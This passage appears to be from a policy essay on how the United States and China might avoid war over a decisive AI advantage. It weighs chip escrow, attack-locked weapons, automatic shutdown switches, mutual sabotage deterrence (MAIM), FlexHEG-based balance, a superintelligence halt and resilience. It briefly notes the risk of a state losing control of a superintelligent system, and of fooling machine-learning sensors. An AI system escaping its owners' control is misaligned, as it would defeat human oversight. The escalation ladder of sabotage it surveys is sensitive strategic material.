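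No verification system of this kind could provide certainty, but earlier agreements have not needed it. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988 while testifying that "absolute, 100 percent verification" did not exist. Under that treaty, however, each side could still retaliate if the other cheated, whereas China might be unable to retaliate if it failed to detect a hidden American AI.

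If China made the promise, it could probably impose the same limits on its companies more quickly, but other countries would find them harder to check. Chinese engineers would run greater risks by reporting a violation, and foreign inspectors could not be sure that the people they interviewed were free to speak. China would therefore have to rely more on chips and monitoring devices, the layers that need the most work.

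## Pledged assets and weapons that cannot strike first

If American restraint rested on limits built into AI systems, one hidden model without those limits could undo it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider three mechanisms that apply to other things a state owns. The United States could hand over assets that it would lose if it trampled China, build weapons that work only in response to an attack, or set up its own key assets to shut down if it struck first. Patell and Guest call all three speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and that it is far from obvious that it should. They intend these mechanisms for a future in which preventive war looks likely enough to justify drastic measures.

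### A deposit of AI chips

Escrow imposes a reducible cost. An independent third party holds a state's assets, keeps them if the state attacks its rival, and otherwise returns them later. One difficulty is deciding when to return them. If the agreement named a date, an aggressive United States, for example, could behave well until then, collect its deposit and attack the next day.

Patell and Guest look for an asset that could stay in escrow indefinitely because its owner could still use it. They suggest AI chips, since engineers can use a data centre on another continent. The arrangement might work like this:

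1. The United States and China agree on a host country and on what would count as trampling.
2. American companies install a large number of chips there and use them remotely to train and run their models.
3. The host controls the site and its power supply.
4. The chips stay there for as long as the promise lasts.
5. If the host sees the United States trampling China, it seizes or destroys them.

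Alternatively, the host could return the deposit some years after the United States reached a milestone in AI. This would protect China only for a limited time, but China could use that time to catch up or to negotiate a lasting settlement. If Chinese leaders expected to catch up in four years, a five-year deposit might be enough. The two governments would have to agree on when the United States had reached the milestone, and an American government that wanted its chips back would have a reason to say it had reached the milestone too early.

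Most AI chips are now in the wrong place for such a scheme. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The European Union had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If the United States moved a tenth of its computing power to one host country, that country would have about 7 percent of the world's total, more than the European Union and not far behind China.

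### How large the deposit would have to be

If V_D, an aggressive state's gain from trampling its rival, is 50 as before, a deposit worth 50 would be just enough on the day the United States made it. But the same chips would soon matter much less. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the world's total computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Growth may be slowing, since *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

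Suppose American computing power grows at one of these rates and the deposit's value depends on its share of the American total. A deposit first worth 50 would shrink as follows:

| Years after the deposit | Growth of 2.5 times a year | Growth of 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The United States could keep the deposit's value at 50 by sending more chips every year. At the slower rate, 60 percent of the chips in escrow at each year's end would have arrived that year. The deliveries would also give China a warning, because a government planning to break its promise would probably stop them. The warning would help only if China could still respond.

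Patell and Guest also suggest pledging things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. For instance, the United States might deposit the original Declaration of Independence. Its value would not fall as the economy grew, but the threat of losing it would be unlikely to deter a president who was ready to destroy another country.

Even a very expensive deposit might be too small, because a state could be willing to lose it in exchange for permanent dominance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a typical 100-megawatt American data centre at roughly $10 billion over its lifetime. Leaving ten of them in foreign hands would put roughly $100 billion at risk, or about 0.3 percent of what the American economy produces in a year.

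The people who decide whether to attack might not bear the loss, either. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The government would have to buy chips from such companies or compel them to take part, and an aggressive president might not care much about their shareholders' losses. The companies would also prefer to move abroad the work they could most easily do without. If the military's models ran in Virginia and the chips abroad were used only to answer customers' questions, losing those chips would do little to stop an attack or punish the government for it.

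### Whether the host would act

An American government strong enough to overpower China might also be strong enough to take back its pledged chips. Patell and Guest offer a partial answer, which is that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack. The United States would then have to strike China and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking China alone.

The host might still fail to act. If it had only a 60 percent chance of destroying the chips in time, an aggressive government would lose an average of 30 from a deposit of 50, so the deposit would have to be about 83 to deter it. The host would also know that the United States had just overpowered a nuclear-armed state. Destroying the chips would come too late to save China and might make the host the next target. If the United States brought down the Chinese government by covert means, the host might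 not know whom to blame.

China and the United States would disagree about which country should host the deposit. Washington would want a friendly host, but a host that depended on American protection would be the least likely to carry out the penalty. Agreements made in May 2025 provide for large American-backed data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that governments hosting American data centres may gain leverage over the United States, legally compel companies to disclose data or change their operations, or expose the equipment to theft. The deposit is meant to give the host leverage, but the host could also use it in a quarrel over oil or trade. If the host copied the models on the chips, it might sell the copies to China.

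Escrow is nearly feasible with present technology. Remote computing is routine, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates and 24 in the United States. That would be too slow if powerful AI were a year away, though the parties could use an existing site. The bigger obstacle is political. A government might agree to a small deposit as a gesture, but it would probably refuse one large enough to restrain an aggressive successor.

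China would have less to pledge. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, although these companies can also rent computing power abroad. Rented chips would make a poor deposit because they belong to someone else and the United States has already tightened China's access to them. If China sent a large share of its own chips abroad, it would lose secure control of chips it needs to catch up.

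### Weapons that unlock only after an attack

A second mechanism would remove the means of attack instead of punishing an attack. It draws on the idea of *active shields*, weapons with built-in limits on their use in attack, which comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book about nanotechnology and other future technologies. As Patell and Guest relate, Drexler observed that defence has traditionally required weapons that are also useful for attack. A weapon that could fire only after its owner had come under attack would be useful for defence but not for a first strike. If that limit held, it would be a foreclosure guarantee for that weapon.

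The simplest lock would depend on location. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that disables itself if it enters an adversary's airspace. Its computer would only have to establish where the missile was, a factual question with one answer. But an owner who wanted to cheat might feed it false navigation signals. Locating a device can be difficult whenever its owner has something to hide, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) assesses whether regulators could locate smuggled AI chips.

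But a missile that could never enter Chinese airspace could not retaliate against China either, so the United States would give up part of its deterrent. Location locks would suit other weapons better, such as drones that hunt submarines. If American drones were built to stop working near the Chinese coast, China's missile submarines would have a refuge there.

A lock that opened only after an attack would preserve the ability to retaliate, but its computer would have to determine whether an attack had taken place. That question often has no agreed answer. A satellite might fail because of a fault, a collision or a weapon. A cyberattack on a power station might come from China, from criminals or from a third country hoping to start a war. The governments would also have to decide whether a blockade of Taiwan or a strike on an American base in Japan counted as an attack on the United States.

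Interceptors that unlock only during an attack could still help a state get away with a first strike. Suppose the United States had missile interceptors that unlocked only when sensors detected missiles heading for American cities. It could attack China's nuclear forces with other weapons, and when China fired its surviving missiles in return, the interceptors would unlock as designed and shoot them down. To prevent this, the system would also have to establish who attacked first.

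Both sides would have reasons to deceive the system. An American government planning a first strike could unlock its weapons by feeding the sensors a fake Chinese attack, and China could keep those weapons locked by jamming the sensors before a real attack. Today's machine-learning systems are vulnerable to this kind of deliberate deception, and Patell and Guest note that some experts expect them to remain so without a focused effort. Negotiations over the design would also be difficult, because each government would want conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

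The locks would also have to cover most of the arsenal. If the United States had 2,000 long-range weapons (an invented figure) and locked 90 percent of them, it could still use 200 in a surprise attack. If AI had made those 200 much more accurate, they might be enough. China would therefore have to check that each locked weapon was what the United States said it was, that nobody had removed the lock, and that no factory was making unlocked replacements.

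A partial system could still be useful. Patell and Guest point out that a rival's calculations would change if a defensive strike would probably succeed and a first strike would probably fail. China's old practice of storing most of its nuclear warheads apart from its missiles had a similar effect without computers.

Location locks could use existing navigation equipment, although making them hard to tamper with would take more work. No one has a lock that can reliably recognise a first strike, and building one would take major advances in sensors and machine learning. Governments might accept location locks on a few new kinds of weapon, but they are very unlikely to let a rival inspect their whole arsenal or to trust their survival to a computer that might fail to recognise an attack.

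### What locks on nuclear weapons do

States already lock some of their most dangerous weapons. *Permissive action links*, such as those on American bombs, prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Patell and Guest take these locks as evidence that a state can credibly restrict the use of certain weapons.

But permissive action links restrain individuals, not the state, because the government controls the authorisation codes. They would stop a rogue American colonel from attacking China, but not a president. To restrain the United States itself, someone else would have to hold the codes. If China held them, the United States could not retaliate against China without Chinese permission. A neutral country might refuse to release them, or might be unable to after a surprise attack.

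Russia held such a key after the Soviet collapse, when it controlled the launch codes for the missiles in Ukraine. But a state that physically holds a weapon may eventually find a way to bypass the lock, and AI that was better than people at engineering would presumably find one sooner.

### Assets that shut down after a first strike

The third mechanism, *automatic degradation*, would be triggered by a first strike and would disable or destroy some of the attacker's own key assets, such as its AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike.

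This resembles escrow with a machine in place of the host country. The threat of American revenge would not deter a machine, which would remove one of escrow's main problems, but the others would remain. The loss would still have to outweigh V_D, and a penalty imposed after an attack would not save China. The United States might also build new AI systems outside the mechanism. Patell and Guest suggest that discovering such a project could trigger the penalty too, but the sensors would then have to detect secret laboratories as well as attacks.

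### How sanctions on Iran returned

The closest diplomatic precedent is the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted those sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Under Resolution 2231, if a participant in the deal notified the Security Council of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted (UN News, 2025). This reversed the usual effect of the veto. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and Iran's friends on the Council could not block their return.

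Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in the Security Council to continue sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions for six months. They returned on 27 September, New York time. The sanctions include an arms embargo, a ban on enriching uranium, limits on missile work, a global asset freeze and travel bans, according to RFE/RL's *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails* (2025).

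The mechanism did impose a serious penalty over the objections of two permanent members of the Security Council, but the governments never agreed that the trigger was valid. Russia's ambassador said that the three European countries had no legal grounds to use it and had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. Iran's president called the outcome "unfair, unjust and illegal", Rudaw reports. Russia and China said they would not recognise the reinstated sanctions, according to Particle.news' *UN Reinstates Iran Sanctions After European Snapback Trigger*. Sanctions work only if other countries apply them, so their refusal weakened the penalty even though nobody could veto it.

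A switch in a data centre would not need Russia's cooperation, but the dispute over whether to trigger it would be worse than in Iran's case. That dispute concerned uranium stocks and access for inspectors. Diplomats had 30 days to argue about it, and three governments chose when that period began. An AI-run first strike might last an hour, and the system would have to decide without human judgement who had started the fighting, while each side accused the other.

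The penalty also made Iran harder to monitor. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* describes Iran's threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the sanctions returned. After they returned, Iran moved to suspend its latest agreement with the IAEA. A nuclear-armed state that had just lost its data centres because of a disputed trigger could respond far more dangerously.

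### False alarms and loopholes

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, which develops Drexler's idea of active shields, recounts how the officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded the warning. If an active shield made the same mistake, it would unlock weapons, but people could still decide not to fire them. An automatic penalty would take effect without giving anyone the chance to disregard the false alarm.

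Even a very reliable system would be dangerous if it ran long enough. Suppose it checked for a first strike every hour and had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time. Over ten years it would make 87,600 checks and have about an 8 percent chance of wrongly disabling the country's assets. Designers could require two independent sensor networks to agree, which would make an accidental false alarm extremely unlikely. But if each network detected 90 percent of real first strikes, both would detect only 81 percent. With V_D at 50, the penalty would then have to rise from 50 to about 62 to deter an aggressive government, and each remaining false alarm would do more damage.

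These figures assume honest mistakes, but China could also fake the signs of an American first strike, wait for American military data centres to shut down and then attack. A larger penalty would give an enemy more reason to try this. To fool an active shield, China would instead have to hide signs of its own attack. Patell and Guest think that forging a properly authenticated message may be harder than jamming one, but that causing a false reading on radar or earthquake sensors may be easier than hiding an attack from them completely.

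An emergency override could stop a false alarm, as the Security Council could have stopped the return of sanctions. But after a real attack, a state with a decisive advantage might be able to use force to obtain an override. If China's consent were necessary, China could demand concessions while American systems stayed offline. As a compromise, the assets could be locked for one day, and for longer only if investigators confirmed the attack. A false alarm would then do less harm. However, losing data centres for even a day could be disastrous during a war, and the attacker could use that day to capture or intimidate the investigators.

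Engineers could connect a remote switch to a data centre's power supply now, but they could not build a trigger that both governments would trust. Even if they could, few leaders would install a device that might disable their own forces during a war. Patell and Guest mention that a cruder version, without the automatic trigger, may already exist because Chinese state-sponsored hacking groups such as Volt Typhoon have gained lasting access to critical American infrastructure. If that access reaches the power supply of military data centres, China could choose to cut the power. But the United States never agreed to this arrangement, and it has every reason to remove the hackers as soon as its AI can find them.

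## Other ways to avoid war: sabotage threats, balance, a halt and resilience

If Chinese hackers can cut the power to American data centres, China can threaten an American AI project without anyone's agreement. Some strategists would build a system of deterrence on such threats. Others would keep the two countries evenly matched, stop the race before anyone wins, or make AI projects and armed forces too resilient to be worth attacking.

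Under the decision rule, China attacks if s × q × t × V_B is greater than c. Restraint mainly lowers t, the chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage to trample China. The alternatives work mainly on the other quantities:

| Strategy | How it could prevent war | Quantity it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage threats | The leader slows down because rivals would wreck a bid for dominance | Lowers q, but only while s stays high |
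| Balance | Neither country gets far enough ahead to overpower the other | Lowers q |
| A halt | Nobody builds the AI that could provide a decisive advantage | Lowers q for as long as the halt lasts |
| Resilience | Attacks on AI projects fail or bring retaliation | Lowers s and raises c |

### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025, states threaten to disable any rival project that seems about to give its owner dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect states to make such threats whether or not anyone recommends them. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects, and military hackers prepare attacks on foreign computers. MAIM's supporters want governments to agree on some rules for such threats and attacks before any government panics.

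The sabotage would escalate in steps. In an article for IAPS, Oscar Delaney lists what China might do, starting with cyberattacks on data centres and the training of new models. China might also secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. More extreme steps include assassinating leading researchers and firing missiles at data centres. The most extreme is exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, which could wreck electronics across the United States. Delaney thinks the extreme steps are much less likely than the mild ones.

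The decision rule shows how the threat could keep the peace. Suppose, with invented numbers as before, that V_B is 100 and that q and t are both 50 percent. China would lose 4 by launching a cyberattack, which would have a 40 percent chance of stopping the American project. The attack would prevent an expected loss of 10, which is more than 4, so American leaders should take the threat seriously. If they slow down and q falls to 10 percent, the attack would prevent an expected loss of only 2, and China would no longer have a reason to launch it.

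China's opinion of American intentions doesn't change in this example. MAIM appeals to Hendrycks and Khoja mainly because it doesn't depend on such a change, since they think states can't trust a rival with superintelligence. They write that Russia "would not take solace in American assurances". Patell and Guest object that this overlooks how states could deliberately build trust.

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend several measures to make MAIM more stable. Governments would agree on an escalation ladder, so that rivals would not mistake a cyberattack for the start of an invasion. They would tie sabotage to specific security interests and keep discussing which activities would provoke it. They would also let rivals verify what their AI projects were doing, and avoid protecting those projects so heavily that it looked like preparation for a breakout.

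Delaney adds measures for governments that prefer MAIM to an American race. They could build data centres far from other important infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. They could also choose less than the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see more and would be less likely to resort to missiles. These measures would raise s and lower c, which normally makes an attack more tempting. MAIM's supporters accept this because a threat is most believable when carrying it out would work and would do the attacker little harm.

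### Whether the sabotage threat would work

In an early critique of MAIM, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that governments would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack, one of the main points Mazarr restates in his own essay. Delaney describes how the United States could exploit this by enlarging its data centres and training runs gradually, so that China never saw a clear moment to act.

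Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold they call an intelligence recursion, which begins when AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They add that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But the start of an intelligence recursion would be harder to notice than a failure of the American power grid, because a company could hand over its last research tasks to AI without outsiders knowing.

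The threshold might also come too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, finds that the proposal falls short of the usual conditions for successful deterrence, such as a clear red line and a credible threat. Abecassis worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years, and that verification could help states enforce earlier red lines.

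Poor intelligence about rivals makes any threshold harder to use. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. In the RAND crisis exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, participants wanted the US government to be able to tell quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, which is even harder for a foreign government to judge.

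Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they blame this on the race for superintelligence, not on MAIM. They are partly right, since frightened leaders would face the same uncertainty without any doctrine. But a public threat adds to the pressure. If China had promised to sabotage a recursion and its analysts then reported a probable one, its leaders might attack on inadequate evidence to avoid looking weak.

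Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leading projects are easier to disrupt than he suggests. Their data centres are hard to hide underground because of their size and heat, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

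This reply is more convincing if the saboteur needs to destroy an entire industry, which would be very hard, than if it only needs to cause a delay. Six months might be enough for China to catch up. Blocking the supply of chips could be especially dangerous because many of the most advanced ones come from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues already fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

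Even a threat of effective sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. Rehman and his co-authors point out that a state that gives in loses its AI project, roughly what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded. If sabotage had a 40 percent chance of working, an American government that badly wanted superintelligence would still have a 60 percent chance of getting it by carrying on. Mazarr adds that a state that finished before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack.

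Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would still be useful against such a government. The government would have to spend money on protection that could have gone into research, and might choose methods that alarmed its rivals less. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would know how aggressive it was and "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". Against a nuclear-armed country, those steps might include the war that MAIM was supposed to prevent.

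The RAND critics most fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and misreads what it sees. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a standing readiness to strike first. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, also contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence. For example, the victim of sabotage might not know who was responsible, while the source of a large missile attack would usually be clear.

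Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM does not need to meet the conditions for nuclear deterrence. It would work by stopping a project before completion, so it needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit. They compare it to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. MAIM also depends on rivals being able to monitor each other's AI projects, and sabotage could make those projects as hard to monitor as Iran's uranium now is.

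The mildest forms of sabotage may also stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) credits MAIM with slowing both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. But if AI projects became very hard to sabotage covertly or by cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain. If better security cut the cyberattack's chance of success in the example above from 40 to 10 percent, the attack would prevent an expected loss of only 2.5, less than its cost of 4. A missile strike with a 90 percent chance of success and a cost of 20 would prevent an expected loss of 22.5, so the only attack still worth making would be the one most likely to start a nuclear war.

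Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplies the 70 percent chance, mentioned earlier, that China would expect to lose nearly all its power by a 60 percent chance that it would then delay the American project by six months or more, and by a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. He thinks the United States would back down more readily if China also limited its own AI. Russia might be less willing to bargain because it has little prospect of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

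If China were ahead, American agencies would have to decide when to sabotage Chinese projects. They would have fewer public sources, so a false alarm might be more likely.

### Keeping the two countries level

Sabotage keeps countries level by holding back the one that is ahead. Governments could also agree to stay level, either by helping the country that is behind or by limiting both.

Most of the detailed proposals rely on FlexHEGs, the tamper-resistant devices that would enforce rules on AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes *controlled deployment*, in which an American company's best models could run on chips in China. The devices would stop China from altering the models or passing them on. The paper also suggests that chips could block a large training run until several states had approved it.

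Aarne and Petrie go further in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They consider a mutual veto, under which the chips would need a regularly renewed operating licence and each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power by withholding renewal. They also consider moving all of the most advanced AI development into one international project, or limiting each country's armed forces to roughly their present size.

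Each arrangement asks for different sacrifices:

| Arrangement | What the leader gives up | What the follower gives up or risks |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's models run on the follower's chips | Exclusive use of its best models | Dependence on models it can't change and might lose |
| Several states approve large training runs | The freedom to extend its lead | The freedom to catch up in secret |
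| A mutual veto over chips | Secure control of its computing power | The same |
| One international project | Its lead and its national control | An independent project of its own |
| A cap on armed forces | The chance to turn AI into a larger arsenal | The chance to build up its defences |

The best argument for balance is that it could lower q substantially without making the two countries exactly equal. If sharing models cut the chance of a growing American lead from 0.7 to 0.2, q would fall from the earlier illustrative figure of 17 percent to about 5 percent. A cap on armed forces would instead make it harder to turn a lead into military power, and Aarne and Petrie think inspectors could verify the cap relatively easily, even without FlexHEGs.

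Fast progress is the main obstacle to keeping two countries level in AI. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a gap that used to take six months to open could open in about 18 days, so sharing models every six months would be far too slow. Approving each large training run would be more promising, because the two countries could slow progress enough to stay level.

Even if the countries had equally capable models, they would still be unequal. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power, so it could run about seven times as many copies of the same model. American chip controls are meant to preserve that difference, so a policy of balance would require Washington to reverse its current policy.

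Capping armed forces also leaves a loophole. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state might gain an advantage without more missiles, through cyberattacks, brilliant strategy or extremely effective persuasion. Limiting the AI models themselves would close this gap better, but inspectors would need tests of the models' abilities that a determined cheat could not fool.

A mutual veto avoids some of these problems because neither side has to measure the gap precisely. It resembles MAIM, except that each side could switch off the other's chips instead of resorting to sabotage, so nothing would be destroyed. But each government would give its rival a way to disable useful computers at the start of a war. Either side might also switch off the other's chips because of a false alarm, or threaten to do so in a trade dispute.

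Sharing the benefits of AI, such as medicines or profits, is easier than sharing the technology, and it would give China more reason to wait. But it would not lower q, since a richer and healthier China could still be unable to retaliate.

If China were ahead, balance would require it to let the United States use its best models. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see long-term advantages in open-source models, which anyone can download, as a way to gain influence around the world. Chinese companies might therefore share ordinary models willingly. The government would be more likely to hold back a model that could help design a decisive weapon, even though balance would require China to share it.

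### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Another way to keep any country from gaining a decisive advantage is for nobody to build superintelligence, at least for now. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman dispute the usual objection that each country would cheat because winning the race would be better than stopping. For the sake of argument, they accept, as supporters of a race believe, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this.

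On those assumptions, a state that races must avoid three dangers. Rivals may attack before it finishes. It may lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower, and the very fast progress needed for a decisive advantage would also make the system hardest to control. Even if the state keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could seize power at home, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. If the state had an 80 percent chance of avoiding each danger (an invented figure), it would have only about a 51 percent chance of avoiding all three.

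Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to halt if the other does. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The table shows what one state gets in each case:

| Choices | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 10 | 10 |
| It races and the other halts | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
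| It halts and the other races | 0 | 0 |

The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers with the 2 and the 0 swapped, because their printed table has them in the wrong places for the game they describe. The prisoner's dilemma uses an invented value of 12 to make winning alone the best result.

Let p be the chance that the other state halts. In the trust dilemma, halting is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so halting is better when p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that states could cooperate even if verification were far from perfect.

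The result depends heavily on how bad it would be to halt alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome, yet they score it only 1 point worse than a race. If halting alone were worth −50, a state would have to be about 86 percent sure that its rival would halt too, so verification would have to be good, though not perfect.

Their example shows why fear of a secret project matters. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. A government that cares most about its own survival would build it despite the danger to humanity. A halt would appeal to that government only if it made a Chinese project much less likely.

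*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) builds on Katzke and Futerman's work with a game-theoretic model of when self-interest would lead states to pause or race. Rendall and colleagues agree with them that a state could win the race and still lose control of its AI. The argument for pausing works only if leaders take the dangers of winning seriously, because no amount of trust is enough in a prisoner's dilemma. The paper quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which fits the prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so American leaders might be harder to persuade.

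### A draft agreement to halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out what a halt might look like. Their main concern is human extinction, but they expect a halt to reduce the risk of war as well. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The main rules would be:

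- **Training.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- **Chips.** Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.
- **Research.** Members would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.
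- **Existing AI.** People could go on using current models and developing safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum computing power allowed, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, search for old ones and interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

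Proposals for a halt cover research as well as training because better methods would otherwise undermine the limit on training. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit five years from now would achieve as much as one 243 times larger does today. A single invention can also bring a large jump. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, brought about as much improvement as two years of ordinary progress.

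Scher and colleagues propose that governments respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, governments could use other means, possibly including force, "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. A joint American and Chinese threat might be very effective against a small country, but a threat against the United States or China would amount to MAIM backed by a treaty. Katzke and Futerman hope that states would rarely need such measures, because the prospect of a war that nobody wants might be enough to deter cheating.

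A successful halt would bring q close to zero while it lasted, and would also protect China from an AI that escaped American control. But it could break down quickly, because countries would keep their chips and a government that left the agreement might resume large-scale training before others could react. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Destroying the chips and chip factories could lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but it would also end most permitted uses, so they prefer inspection and a readiness to enforce the rules.

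The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would hurt the United States in particular, because the country would give up its lead. It would also slow useful technology, expose some secrets and give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades, and they admit that governments do not yet have the political will for one. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information and building confidence.

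Delay makes the proposal harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues warn that the halt needs to begin before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI research. After that, limits on training would not be enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people used existing models. If Rendall and colleagues are right that AI has already begun to speed up its own development, an agreement negotiated now might need those more intrusive controls from the start.

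A partial halt would also be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. China would then have to worry about that country gaining a decisive advantage.

### Making attacks fail

Resilience would leave countries free to keep developing AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster during the transition to AGI, however that transition unfolds. The country would make the companies, data centres and supplies behind its AI harder to disrupt, and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. They draw inspiration from developments that stabilised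 the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers.

Mazarr proposes a broader strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. It includes his proposed pledge not to attack a rival's AI progress, better intelligence on foreign projects, and enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Its central element is resilience. The United States could hide or disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, strengthen the rest, defend it against physical attacks and cyberattacks, and keep spare capacity.

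Dispersal and defence would lower s, the chance that an attack succeeds. In the earlier example of a cyberattack with a 20 percent chance of success, China would attack if t was above 20 percent. If better defences cut the chance of success to 5 percent, that threshold would rise to 80 percent. American leaders could achieve this without convincing China of anything about their intentions, and could do most of the work without China's cooperation.

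Mazarr also wants countries to keep a wide range of ways to retaliate, which would raise c. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how this protects nuclear powers. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of acting at all. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than:

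(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If D is 100 and I is too small to matter, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 100. If the enemy protects its forces better and the chance falls to 10 percent, the prize has to exceed 900.

The same paper argues that this protection would disappear in a race to AGI. If the winner dominated its rival in every field, the loser would be unable to retaliate, so it would have a strong reason to act early. This objection is serious if one assumes total dominance. Mazarr rejects that assumption because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. Fearon's arguments about submarines and decoys also suggest that a nuclear power could keep its ability to retaliate.

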